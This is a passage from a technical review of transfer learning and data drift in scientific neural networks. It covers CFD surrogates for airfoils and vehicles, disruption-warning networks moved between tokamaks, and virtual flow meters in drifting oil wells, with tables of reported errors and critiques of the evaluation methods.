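| Shape target | Designed to keep the flow smooth for longer | Left out | 36,412 |
| Transition target | Same family as the shape target | Modelled | 34,585 |

All three datasets use the same basic turbulence model and cover the same speeds, Reynolds numbers and angles of attack (−2 to 6 degrees). The network, a U-Net with 22 million weights, predicts the velocity and pressure around the airfoil, and the lift coefficient follows from the surface pressure. The team put all simulations of each airfoil in the same split, so no test airfoil appeared in the training data.

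The network's average lift error was 0.027 on new airfoils from the source family. Its zero-shot error was 0.495 on the shape target and 0.330 on the transition target, which are 88% and 94% of the average size of the lift. A network that always predicted zero lift would have an error of 100%. The absolute error is smaller on the transition target only because its test cases produce less lift.

Changing the airfoil family was therefore enough to make the network useless without fine-tuning, although the grid also changed, from 292 to 304 points around the airfoil, and may have contributed. A convolutional network learns patterns over neighbouring grid points, so a different spacing could reduce its accuracy. Recomputing a few source airfoils on the new grid would show how large this effect is. Both targets use the same grid, so the grid change should not bias the comparison between them.

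### How many simulations pretraining saved

Each fine-tuned network was compared with a control trained from scratch. With 1,000 simulations of the shape target, the fine-tuned network had a lift error of 0.0377 and the control had an error of 0.0529. The control needed about 3,250 simulations to reach 0.0377, so pretraining reduced the number of target simulations needed by a factor of about 3.25.

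| Target simulations | Gain, shape target | Gain, transition target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 1.70 |

With 1,000 simulations, adding transition reduced the gain by about a fifth, plausibly because the source simulations contain no information about transition. With 5,000 or more, the gain was larger on the transition target than on the shape target. The transition target is harder to learn, so the control probably needs more data to catch up. With all the training data, the control was only 0.0004 behind on the shape target and 0.0013 behind on the transition target.

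The evidence for the one-fifth reduction is fairly weak. The difference between the two gains has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 1.25, which barely excludes zero. The team also trained no controls with between 1,000 and 5,000 simulations, so the gain depends on how they interpolate between those points. Two other interpolation methods give gains of 2.81 and 4.83 for the shape target instead of about 3.25, although the shape target has the larger gain under all three methods.

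The study also doesn't simulate conventional airfoils with transition, so it can't measure the effect of transition alone. The new airfoils are designed to delay transition, so modelling it may matter more for them than for conventional ones.

The choice of target simulations also affected the gain. The team first used the 1,000 simulations to cover many flow conditions for relatively few airfoils. When they instead used 851 airfoils with about one condition each, the lift error fell on both targets. The gain rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on the shape target, but only from 2.6 to 2.7 on the transition target. Pretraining had already covered the range of speeds and angles, so adding shapes helped more than adding flow conditions.

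Pochinapeddi and colleagues also tested how much of the network has to change. On the shape target, retraining only the output layer and the normalisation settings gave an error of 0.0566, slightly worse than the control's 0.0537 in the same run. Freezing all the pretrained weights and adding small trainable convolutions gave 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 of full fine-tuning. Adding the same convolutions to a frozen, randomly initialised network gave 0.1117. The pretrained features were useful, but the network had to combine them in new ways.

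### Five surrogates and four sets of vehicles

In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) from Siemens and Stanford changed much more at once. They moved each of five surrogates pretrained on 436 DrivAerML simulations to four other public datasets.

| Dataset | Vehicle | Turbulence method | Mesh cells | Scale and air speed |
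| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DrivAerML (source) | Notchback car | RANS–LES hybrid | 160 million | Full size, 38.9 m/s |
| DrivAerNet++ | Three styles of car | Steady RANS | 24 million | Full size, 30 m/s |
| SHIFT-SUV | SUV | RANS–LES hybrid | 45 million | Quarter size, 50 m/s |
| AhmedML | Simple block-like body | RANS–LES hybrid | 15 to 20 million | Laboratory model, 1 m/s |
| WindsorML | Simple square-backed body | LES with a model near the wall | Over 280 million | Laboratory model, 40 m/s |

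SHIFT-SUV and WindsorML also come from different solver software. For the main comparison, the team fine-tuned each surrogate on ten target simulations and trained the same architecture from scratch on the same ten. The next table gives the relative pressure error for two of the surrogates, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere would score 1.

| Surrogate and target | Target error, zero-shot | Target error, from scratch | Target error, fine-tuned | Source error, before → after fine-tuning |
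| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transolver, DrivAerNet++ | 1.020 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.042 → 0.350 |
| Transolver, SHIFT-SUV | 0.733 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.042 → 0.414 |
| Transolver, AhmedML | 1.041 | 0.136 | 0.165 | 0.042 → 0.272 |
| Transolver, WindsorML | 0.794 | 0.427 | 0.255 | 0.042 → 0.333 |
| GeoTransolver, DrivAerNet++ | 1.271 | 0.202 | 0.205 | 0.037 → 0.199 |
| GeoTransolver, SHIFT-SUV | 0.845 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.037 → 0.236 |
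| GeoTransolver, AhmedML | 0.988 | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.037 → 0.226 |
| GeoTransolver, WindsorML | 0.744 | 0.173 | 0.244 | 0.037 → 0.223 |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the zero-shot error in every case, but it beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons across the five surrogates, four targets and two quantities (surface pressure and friction). In 12 comparisons, the two errors were within 5% of each other. In the other 28, fine-tuning had the lower error 13 times and the higher error 15 times, so pretraining was about as likely to hurt as to help.

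The largest gain, for Transolver on WindsorML, is doubtful because the from-scratch error varied widely between training runs (mean 0.427, standard deviation 0.113). The largest loss, for GeoTransolver on the same dataset, is much more reliable because both errors had a standard deviation of only 0.005.

A lower field error did not guarantee a better drag prediction. Compared with training from scratch, fine-tuning the DoMINO surrogate reduced its pressure and friction errors on SHIFT-SUV but raised its drag error from 1.3% to 3.9%. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so small errors in the same direction add up.

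Fine-tuning on each target also made every surrogate less accurate on its source data. Transolver's error on the source cars rose about eightfold after fine-tuning on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations.

### Why pretraining helped airfoils more than vehicles

The learning rate may explain part of the difference, because small steps can leave a network close to its old weights even after its validation error has stopped improving. Nerrise and colleagues used a rate of 0.00005 for fine-tuning and 0.001 for training from scratch. They argue that a randomly initialized network needs larger steps, which is reasonable, but they didn't test higher rates for fine-tuning. The airfoil study used 0.001 for both networks.

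Some of the shift between vehicle datasets also comes from coordinate conventions, which are unrelated to aerodynamics. In WindsorML, the second coordinate is height and the third is width, the reverse of the source data. Nerrise and colleagues kept this convention, so the pretrained surrogates received the WindsorML bodies lying on their side. A randomly initialized network has not learned an orientation, so the mismatch could explain some of the negative transfer on that dataset.

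The effect of pretraining also depends on the amount of target data. The team tested another surrogate, AB-UPT, on AhmedML with several amounts of data. Pretraining lowered its error by 26% with one target simulation and by 8% with four. With 20 simulations, pretraining about doubled the error, from 0.054 to 0.108, and with 150 it made almost no difference. Farazpay and Bora (2026), in *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models*, found a similar pattern with simple one-dimensional equations. Pretraining on related equations made no clear difference with one target trajectory, but with 16 it raised the error from 0.094 to 0.186. They used only a few kinds of source equation and caution against applying the result to larger, more varied pretraining.

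More varied pretraining seems to help. In *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates*, Zhou, Barati Farimani and colleagues (2026) pretrained one network on six datasets of cars and wings, then fine-tuned it on four others. The pretrained network needed 8 to 16 times fewer target simulations than a network trained from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a network pretrained only on DrivAerML. After fine-tuning on eight AhmedML simulations, its error was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for a network trained from scratch. Nerrise and colleagues, however, found that pretraining on DrivAerML hurt three of their five surrogates on AhmedML. The length of training probably explains much of this disagreement. Zhou and colleagues stopped after 400 updates, when a randomly initialized network is still far from its best, while Nerrise and colleagues trained until the validation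 error stopped improving. Zhou and colleagues' network pretrained on six datasets kept its advantage with ten times as many updates, but they do not report results from this longer training for the networks pretrained on a single dataset.

### Why similar shapes can transfer badly

Nerrise and colleagues prove a bound that separates the effect of shape from the effect of everything else:

|R_T − R_S| ≤ L × D + δ

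R_T is a fixed network's average error on the target vehicles. R_S is its average error on the source vehicles, weighted so that those resembling the target vehicles count more. D is the average distance between target and source shapes when they are paired as closely as possible, and L is an upper bound on how fast the target error changes with shape. The last term, δ, is an upper bound on how much the network's average error differs between the source and target simulations of the same shape. It covers differences in the solver, mesh, turbulence model and flow conditions.

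Suppose R_S = 0.04, L = 5, D = 0.02 and δ = 0.15. The target error can be as high as 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.29. If the shapes were identical, D would be zero, but the error could still reach 0.19. Training on more source shapes can't reduce δ, because δ comes from a concept shift.

Estimating δ requires solutions from both simulations for the same shapes. The bound explains why similar shapes don't guarantee a low target error, but it doesn't predict negative transfer. That would require comparing the errors of a pretrained network and one trained from scratch, and the bound covers the error of only one network.

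The SHIFT-SUV results seem to show that the physics term is important. The median distance from the source cars is about the same for SHIFT-SUV (0.022 body lengths) as for DrivAerNet++ (0.020). Yet fine-tuning did better in only 5 of 15 comparisons on SHIFT-SUV (now including drag), against 9 of 15 on DrivAerNet++.

The turbulence method is unlikely to explain why pretraining helped less on SHIFT-SUV than on DrivAerNet++, because SHIFT-SUV uses a hybrid method, as the source data does, and DrivAerNet++ does not. SHIFT-SUV may be easier to learn. Trained from scratch on ten simulations, Transolver reached an error of 0.103 on SHIFT-SUV, compared with 0.215 on DrivAerNet++, so pretraining had less error to reduce.

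The distance measure is also coarse. It takes 1,024 points on each vehicle's surface and averages the distance from each point to the nearest point on the other vehicle. With so few points, even two random samples from the same car would be roughly 0.02 body lengths apart. The measure can distinguish a car from a simple block but may hardly distinguish a car from an SUV.

### Replaying source data with a gradient check

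Replay means continuing to train on source simulations during fine-tuning. PhysGuard restricts changes to selected weights, whereas replay lets all the weights move but keeps correcting errors on the source. Nerrise and colleagues' version, GeoReplay, favours source vehicles that resemble the target. At each step it calculates one gradient from target data, g_T, and one from source data, g_S, and then:

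1. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.
2. If the cosine is zero or negative, it drops the source gradient and takes an ordinary fine-tuning step.
3. If the cosine is positive, it rescales g_S to the length of g_T, multiplies it by the cosine and a chosen strength λ, and adds it to g_T.

For example, let g_T = (1, 0), g_S = (3, 4) and λ = 1. The cosine is 0.6, and g_S rescaled to length one is (0.6, 0.8). GeoReplay adds 0.6 times this rescaled vector to g_T, which gives a combined gradient of (1.36, 0.48). If g_S were (−3, 4), the cosine would be −0.6, so GeoReplay would add nothing and the gradient would stay at (1, 0).

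GeoReplay gave a lower source error than ordinary fine-tuning in 77 of 80 settings (five surrogates, four targets and four amounts of target data), by a median factor of 2.8. The median target error differed by only 0.2%. The next table shows the results for Transolver with ten target simulations.

| Method | DrivAerNet++: source error | DrivAerNet++: target error | SHIFT-SUV: source error | SHIFT-SUV: target error |
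| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.350 | 0.197 | 0.414 | 0.097 |
| L2-SP penalty | 0.457 | 0.219 | 0.424 | 0.157 |
| EWC penalty | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.112 |
| Replay without the check | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.113 |
| GeoReplay | 0.096 | 0.197 | 0.080 | 0.098 |

Replay of any kind limited forgetting far better than the two penalties. The gradient check had a smaller effect than replay itself. Simple replay, with randomly chosen source vehicles and no check, preserved more source accuracy than GeoReplay. It usually reduced target accuracy only slightly, though it raised the SHIFT-SUV error by 16%. GeoReplay did not eliminate negative transfer, since GeoTransolver's error on WindsorML was 0.237 with GeoReplay, compared with 0.173 when trained from scratch.

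Nerrise and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small GeoReplay step can't raise the error on the target training data, because the check prevents the method from adding a source gradient that opposes the target gradient. Ordinary gradient descent has the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to new vehicles, and with ten training simulations a network can easily improve on those ten and get worse on others. It also doesn't ensure a lower source error or a better result than ordinary fine-tuning. When each step uses only a sample of the target data, the guarantee covers only that sample.

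Replay also requires the source data. Keum and Warey point out that a company may receive a pretrained network from another organisation without the simulations used to train it.

### When forgetting matters

Nerrise and colleagues rank methods by the geometric mean of source and target error, which weights them equally. For Transolver on SHIFT-SUV, this score is 0.200 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.089 with GeoReplay. A team that designs only SUVs would see almost no difference, because the target errors are 0.097 and 0.098, respectively.

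A sensor that alternates between old and new conditions needs to keep its old accuracy. If the operators always know which conditions apply, they can keep both sets of weights and switch between them. Replay is more useful when they don't know, but then the inputs must reveal the conditions. Zhou and colleagues mixed similar-looking cars from DrivAerML and DrivAerNet++, and a network that received only the shapes did as well as one that also received each car's dataset label. They think small differences in the meshes or in how the shapes were generated revealed the dataset. When they hid the angle of attack of a set of delta wings, however, the error rose from 0.068 to 0.450 because the same wing now had several right answers, a problem that replay can't solve.

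For a sensor that never returns to its old conditions, a higher source error can be a sign that fine-tuning worked. A network perfectly fine-tuned for the invented pressure tap makes no error in the tunnel, but it outputs 12.8 degrees for the simulated reading at 12 degrees.

The difficult case is a sensor that will later operate in conditions covered by the simulation but not by the new measurements. Error on the simulated data for those conditions is a useful warning, but only to the extent that the simulation models them accurately. A few real measurements from those conditions, kept out of fine-tuning, would be a better test.

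## Moving a warning model from one fusion device to another

The flow measurements in RealPDEBench and the Sandia cone study each came from a single tunnel. Fusion researchers can test a network at a second facility, because several laboratories run similar machines and keep records of thousands of experiments. The networks that warn of trouble in these machines learn almost entirely from measurements, so their errors on a new machine are evidence about the effect of changing facilities, not the effect of simulator errors.

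A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which strong magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into ions and electrons. Each run of the machine is called a discharge, and some discharges end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that throws its heat onto the vessel and puts large electromagnetic forces on the structure. Today's machines survive most disruptions. Kates-Harbeck, Svyatkovskiy and Tang (2019), in *Predicting disruptive instabilities in controlled fusion plasmas through deep learning*, point out that ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France, can withstand only a few, so it will never supply many training examples.

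With about 30 ms of warning, a control system can inject gas or shattered frozen pellets to end the discharge with less damage. A warning network reads the sensors every few milliseconds and returns a risk score, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A missed disruption can damage the machine, and a false alarm ends a healthy discharge unnecessarily.

### Why the same signals look different

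The networks take in signals such as the plasma's current, density, radiated power, and X-ray brightness along several lines of sight, as well as the voltages in magnetic coils around the vessel. Most tokamaks have sensors for all of these, but the readings differ from one machine to another. Several of the transfer tests use J-TEXT, a small tokamak in Wuhan, and EAST, a larger one in Hefei.

| | J-TEXT | EAST |
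| --- | --- | --- |
| Radius of the ring | 1.05 m | 1.85 m |
| Radius of the plasma's cross-section | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| Typical plasma current | 200 kA | 450 kA |
| Typical length of a discharge | 0.8 s | 10 s |

A device's size affects how fast a disruption develops. To account for this, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*, use the resistive time, which grows with the square of the plasma's radius and also depends on its resistivity. This time is about 25 ms on J-TEXT and over 500 ms on EAST, so they took the last 25 ms before a disruption as the warning phase on J-TEXT and the last 125 ms on EAST.

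Different sampling intervals add to the difference between machines. The network in *Hybrid deep learning architecture for general disruption prediction across tokamaks* (Zhu, Rea and colleagues, 2020) takes ten consecutive readings of each signal. The readings are 5 ms apart on Alcator C-Mod, a compact tokamak at MIT, and 25 ms apart on EAST, so ten readings cover about 50 ms on C-Mod and 250 ms on EAST.

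Devices also differ in their instruments and in how their data are processed. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had noisy raw profiles of temperature and density from JET, a large tokamak in Britain, but smooth fitted curves from DIII-D, a smaller one in California. Partway through the DIII-D records, the unit for heating power changes from megawatts to kilowatts. The team did not convert the values to a single unit, so the earlier discharges appeared to have almost no heating.

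Zhu and colleagues put the signals on a common scale by subtracting each signal's average on a given machine and dividing by its standard deviation there. This requires recordings from the new machine, so their tests with "no target data" probably used some information about the target machine. That information would not be available before a tokamak's first discharge.

Rescaling also can't remove a concept shift. For example, a pattern that precedes a disruption on EAST might be harmless on C-Mod. Zhu and colleagues allowed for this by softening the labels of discharges from other machines, such as from 1 to slightly less than 1, which improved their scores a little.

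### Scores with no target data and with a few discharges

These studies mostly report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen disruptive discharge has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Kates-Harbeck and colleagues trained a network on DIII-D and tested it on JET. Its AUC was 0.836 with no JET discharges in training and 0.911 after they added 21, of which five were disruptive. They did not train a network on the 21 alone, so it is unclear how much the DIII-D data contributed to the second score. The AUC of their best conventional method, based on decision trees, rose from 0.616 to 0.851 with the same 21 discharges, which suggests that a few discharges from the target device can improve predictions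 a lot.

Zhu and colleagues trained on two machines and tested on a third, with less success.

| New machine | AUC, no discharges from it | AUC, 20 discharges added | AUC, trained only on its own data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAST | 0.806 | 0.837 | 0.973 |
| DIII-D | 0.659 | 0.765 | 0.947 |
| C-Mod | 0.588 | 0.631 | 0.801 |

They then varied the training data to find out what carried over. The AUC on EAST reached 0.959 when they trained on 1,424 disruptive discharges from the other two machines together with 20 disruptive and 5,995 healthy ones from EAST. Adding 7,205 healthy discharges from the other machines made the result worse. The pattern was the same whichever machine they treated as new, and when they used all of its disruptive discharges.

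The proposed explanation is that normal operation is specific to each machine, while plasmas close to a disruption behave similarly across machines. For example, the voltage around the ring tends to rise on several machines as a disruption approaches. This is convenient for operators of a new tokamak, who can collect normal discharges safely, but they would still need thousands of them to match this experiment.

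### Fine-tuning on 20 discharges from EAST

In *Transferable Cross-Tokamak Disruption Prediction with Deep Hybrid Neural Network Feature Extractor*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2022) ran the control that Kates-Harbeck and colleagues had left out. They pretrained a network on 494 J-TEXT discharges. On J-TEXT, it predicted 96% of disruptions at least 10 ms ahead and raised false alarms in 9% of healthy discharges. They then froze the early layers, which extract short patterns from each signal, and fine-tuned the rest on ten disruptive and ten healthy EAST discharges.

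| Training | Result on 360 later EAST discharges |
| --- | --- |
| From scratch on 1,896 EAST discharges | Best |
| Pretrained on J-TEXT, later layers fine-tuned on 20 from EAST | Almost as good |
| Pretrained on J-TEXT, all feature layers frozen, new classifier trained on 20 from EAST | Worse, but better than the rest |
| From scratch on J-TEXT data mixed with the 20 from EAST | Much worse |
| From scratch on the 20 from EAST | About the same as mixing |
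| Pretrained on J-TEXT, zero-shot | Worst |

Pretraining helped, since the fine-tuned network did far better than the same design trained on the 20 EAST discharges alone. Mixing the two machines' data did not help much, probably because the J-TEXT examples far outnumbered those from EAST. The zero-shot network did worse than the one trained on only the 20 EAST discharges.

Zheng and colleagues report only curves for EAST, not true or false alarm rates at a chosen threshold. They also selected 20 discharges at random only once, and kept no separate EAST discharges for validation in the transfer tests. The curves show that a good threshold existed, but the tests don't establish whether an operator could have found it.

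*Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) uses the same pair of machines but replaces the raw signals with quantities that physicists already associate with disruptions. It also aligns the two machines' features using CORAL, which matches how the features vary together. In a conference poster by Shen, the AUC was 0.642 with no EAST data. With 110 EAST discharges, ten of them disruptive, the AUC was 0.764 when the data were mixed and 0.890 with a version of CORAL that uses the labels. Training on all 1,896 EAST discharges gave 0.936.

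At the threshold that caught 90% of disruptions, the aligned network raised false alarms in 25.56% of healthy discharges, even though its AUC of 0.890 seems close to 0.936. Stopping that many healthy discharges would make a tokamak hard to use.

### One threshold, two false-alarm rates

A network's scores can rise on a new machine simply because normal operation there differs from the training data. In a hypothetical example, a network scores five healthy and five disruptive discharges on each of two machines. Every score is 30 points higher on the new machine, but the alarm threshold stays at 40.

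| | Peak scores, healthy | Peak scores, disruptive | False alarms | Disruptions caught | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old machine | 5, 12, 15, 20, 35 | 30, 45, 50, 60, 65 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.96 |
| New machine | 35, 42, 45, 50, 65 | 60, 75, 80, 90, 95 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.96 |

The false-alarm rate has gone from 0 to 80%, but the AUC hasn't changed, because it depends only on the order of the scores. On both machines, 24 of the 25 pairs of a healthy and a disruptive discharge are in the right order. Raising the threshold to 70 restores the original alarm rates. But to choose 70, the operators need scores from the new machine and have to know which discharges were healthy.

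*Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (Ai, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports how the scores of a network trained on the J-TEXT tokamak changed after training on data from another tokamak, EAST. The network compresses the sensor signals and reconstructs them, and a large reconstruction error signals a possible disruption. For one EAST discharge, the J-TEXT-trained network's average error was 5.08 during normal operation and 42.9 shortly before the disruption. After training on one EAST discharge, the errors were 0.97 and 18.6, and after training on 200, they were 0.37 and 15.6. The alarm threshold from J-TEXT was so low that it would set off an alarm as soon as the first EAST discharge began.

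They therefore reset the threshold for each discharge, using the errors during normal operation in the one before:

threshold = the larger of 2m and m + 8s

Here m is the average error and s its standard deviation. If m = 0.10 and s = 0.01, the threshold is 0.20. In a rougher discharge with s = 0.03, it is 0.34, which leaves room for harmless fluctuations. If the next discharge starts with a clearly different error that is still below the threshold, the system recalculates the threshold from the first 100 ms of that discharge. If the error is already above the threshold, the system raises an alarm. Once the operators confirm that the machine can run normally, the threshold goes up for the next discharge.

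Ai and colleagues tested this on 350 EAST discharges in chronological order, retraining the network after each one. It detected 85.88% of disruptions at least 20 ms ahead and raised false alarms in 6.15% of healthy discharges. The same kind of network trained on ample EAST data had detected almost the same share of disruptions, 86.00%, but with a false alarm rate of only 3.50%.

This is the most encouraging transfer result, though it doesn't quite reproduce the start of a new machine. The discharges are numbered between 54,000 and 97,000, so EAST's operators already had long experience. The method also uses the start of each discharge as its reference for normal readings, so if a fault is already present in the first 100 ms but too weak to trigger the alarm, the system will treat the faulty readings as normal. During the test, EAST reversed its magnetic field after 200 discharges, and the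 errors jumped. Gradual drift, as in oil and gas wells, doesn't produce such an obvious signal.

Thresholds are difficult to set even when the machine stays the same. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, trained and tested networks separately on C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST. They chose each threshold on separate calibration discharges so that about 1% of healthy ones would set off an alarm. On DIII-D, they trained their best method three times from different random starting weights. Across the three runs, its ranking score, a relative of the AUC that suits rare events better, stayed between 0.773 and 0.865. But the F1 score, which combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613.

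Part of this variation came from the calibration discharges, even though there were several hundred of them. Ten healthy discharges, the number Zheng and colleagues used for fine-tuning, are far too few for calibration. If a threshold gives no false alarms in ten healthy discharges, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With no false alarms in 100 discharges, the limit is 3%.

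### Zero-shot transfer in 2026

Liu and colleagues tried to predict disruptions on a new machine without using experiments from it. They trained a network on EAST, the larger machine, and tested it on 1,596 discharges from the smaller J-TEXT, of which 296 were disruptive. On EAST, the network detected 91% of disruptions with a 10% false alarm rate. On J-TEXT, the same network raised false alarms in 91% of healthy discharges.

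| Training | Disruptions caught on J-TEXT | False alarms on J-TEXT | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAST only, from scratch | 99% | 91% | 8 points |
| Pretrained on unlabelled EAST data, then fine-tuned on EAST | 79% | 56% | 23 points |
| The same, plus simulated J-TEXT signals | 92% | 73% | 19 points |
| The same, with the simulated signals adjusted | 69% | 45% | 24 points |

To produce the simulated signals, a physics code models the J-TEXT plasma, and a second calculation predicts what the device's sensors would read. Simulator error enters these studies only through these signals, which increased false alarms when used unmodified. Giving each simulated signal the average frequency content of real EAST recordings then reduced false alarms to 45%.

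Liu and colleagues report a final improvement in accuracy from 50% to 57%. A system that never raised an alarm would be 81% accurate, because most of the discharges were healthy. At the final rates, about 204 of 789 alarms, or roughly one in four, would be correct.

Much of the improvement may also be equivalent to raising the alarm threshold. If operators ignored a random fifth of the pretrained network's alarms, it would catch 63% of disruptions with 45% false alarms. The adjusted signals raised the share of disruptions caught to 69%, six points higher. The test may also have used some data from J-TEXT experiments, because the paper describes a final step that aligns the simulated features with features from the target machine's experimental data.

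The original network's 91% false-alarm rate could mean that it ranked J-TEXT discharges badly, or that it ranked them well but its threshold was far too low. Liu and colleagues report neither an AUC for J-TEXT nor alarm rates with a reset threshold. Applying other thresholds to the existing scores would show which explanation is right.

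## Flow meters in oil and gas wells whose conditions drift

In an oil well, the reservoir, the fluid and the valves change a little every month, even though the instruments stay in place. This drift is more gradual than the sudden change in data when a warning network is moved to another tokamak. Most of the models below were trained on measurements from the wells, so their errors on later data show the effect of gradual drift without any simulator error.

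### Flow from pressures and a valve position

Operators need to know how much oil, gas and water each well produces, but all three arrive mixed in one pipe. A multiphase flow meter measures the mixture continuously, with a typical error of about 10%. A test separator is more accurate, with errors as low as 2% for gas and 1% for oil. Operators send one well's output through it for a few hours, and ordinary instruments measure each fluid after it has separated. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (Grimstad, Hotvedt and colleagues, 2021) gives these figures and reports that wells are usually tested once or twice a month, though some are tested only twice a year.

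A virtual flow meter calculates the flow from sensors that the well already has. It usually models the choke, the adjustable valve that controls production. For a liquid of density ρ, the flow Q through the choke is roughly

Q = C × A(u) × √(2(p₁ − p₂)/ρ)

Here A(u) is the open area at valve position u, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures before and after the valve, and C accounts for losses. Gas complicates the relation because it expands as it passes through the valve. A data-driven virtual meter instead learns the relation from past flow measurements. Engineers use it to estimate flow between tests or when a multiphase meter fails.

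### What changes in a well

The pressure falls as the reservoir empties. If the pressure drop across the choke falls from 40 to 30 bar, the formula gives 13% less flow through the same opening. Operators can compensate by enlarging the opening by about 15%. The formula still holds, so this is a covariate shift.

In the training data, pressure and valve opening changed together while the flow stayed the same. A network that always predicted that flow would fit those data well but fail once the valve was fully open and production began to decline.

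Sand in the fluid also wears the valve. If wear enlarges the real opening by 10%, the same readings correspond to 10% more flow, which is a concept shift. In *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022), Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland expect covariate shift to cause most of the drift, but note that it is hard to tell apart from concept shift. A change in the fluid mix can be either, depending on whether the model receives the mix as an input.

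### Errors on past and later data

Grimstad and colleagues trained a separate small network for each of 60 wells in five fields. Multiphase meters supplied the data for 46 wells, with an average of 1,393 measurements each. The other 14 wells had only separator tests, with an average of 163 each.

Most of the networks were Bayesian, which means they have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. To make a prediction, the software draws many sets of weights from this distribution and runs the network with each set. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the weights, and a separate term accounts for noise in the flow measurement.

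The team tested the networks on past data by holding back three months from the middle of each well's record, and on later data by holding back the last three months.

| Network | Past data, median well | Past data, 90th percentile | Later data, median well | Later data, 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Bayesian, fixed noise | 4.8% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 29.3% |
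| Bayesian, learned constant noise | 5.3% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 32.5% |
| Bayesian, learned noise that grows with flow | 5.9% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 24.3% |

Errors were roughly twice as high on the last three months of a record as on data from the middle. The middle has training data on both sides, so the network mostly interpolates there, while the last three months require extrapolation. The team's standard for industrial use was an error of at most 10% in at least 90% of wells, which no network met, even on data from the middle of a record. The Bayesian networks helped most in the difficult wells.

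With the best noise model, the stated uncertainty was fairly reliable. In wells with meters, the 95% intervals contained 97% of past measurements and 90% of later ones. In wells with separator tests, they contained 100% and 92%. These figures are medians across wells, so coverage was lower in many of them. With fixed noise, the intervals in the separator wells contained only 37.5% of later measurements.

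Adding older training data stopped helping after about 600 measurements, which went back 18 months on average. This suggests that retraining on recent data would be more useful than collecting a longer history.

### Updating every six months, every two weeks or every time

Hotvedt and colleagues tested repeated updating on ten wells in a Norwegian field, using 26,743 measurements from more than five years. They compared six models:

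- Linear regression.
- A neural network for each well.
- A multi-task network, which shares most of its weights between wells and keeps a few for each one.
- A physical model of the choke.
- A hybrid that adds a neural network's correction to the physical model's output.
- A hybrid in which a neural network rescales the valve's open area.

In batch updating, the team retrained each model on all the data collected so far, either every six months or every two weeks. In online updating, they adjusted the current weights after every measurement, taking at most 20 small steps using only that measurement. The table gives average errors across the wells.

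| Model | Meter and tests: 6 months | Meter and tests: 2 weeks | Meter and tests: online | Tests only: 6 months | Tests only: 2 weeks | Tests only: online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | 16.8% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 43.2% | 37.1% | 44.3% |
| Neural network | 12.4% | 10.5% | 3.2% | 40.7% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Multi-task network | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
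| Hybrid, added correction | 14.2% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 18.7% |
| Hybrid, rescaled area | 12.4% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 11.6% |
| Physical model | 18.1% | 15.7% | 4.2% | 21.8% | 20.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 13.7% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 25.7% | 23.3% | 22.4% |

With data from a multiphase meter, online updating cut the average error by 73% compared with updating every six months. But measurements arrived less than a day apart on average, and the flow rarely changes much in a day. Using the last measured flow as the prediction was more accurate than nearly all the batch-updated models.

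The low online error also depends on a working meter, because the updates stop when the meter fails. The study does not report how quickly the backup's error grows after that, which an operator relying on it would need to know. The models also received the shares of oil and gas in the fluid, which the team calculated from the measured flows, so a backup would have to estimate these shares too.

Part of the gain from online updating may come from discarding old data rather than from updating more often. Batch updating gives measurements from years ago the same weight as new ones, while online updating uses only the newest. Retraining every two weeks on only the last few months of data would show how large that part is.

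### When updating failed to help

When separator tests were the only data, frequent updating helped little. Online updating gave a higher error than updating every six months in 24 of the 60 combinations of ten wells and six models, compared with one of 60 when meter data were available. For the hybrid model with an added correction, the best online learning rate was so small that the model hardly changed, but its error was still lower than that of the same hybrid retrained every two weeks (18.7% against 24.5%).

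Hotvedt and colleagues attribute this to irregular testing. The gap between two tests of a well ranged from less than a day to more than a year, so no single learning rate suited them all. The reasoning is easy to follow in an invented example. Suppose the model's output drifts away from the true flow by d between tests, and each test has a random error of typical size σ. After each test, the update removes a fraction k of the difference between model and test. After many updates, the typical error just before the next test is

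√((d/k)² + σ²k/(2 − k))

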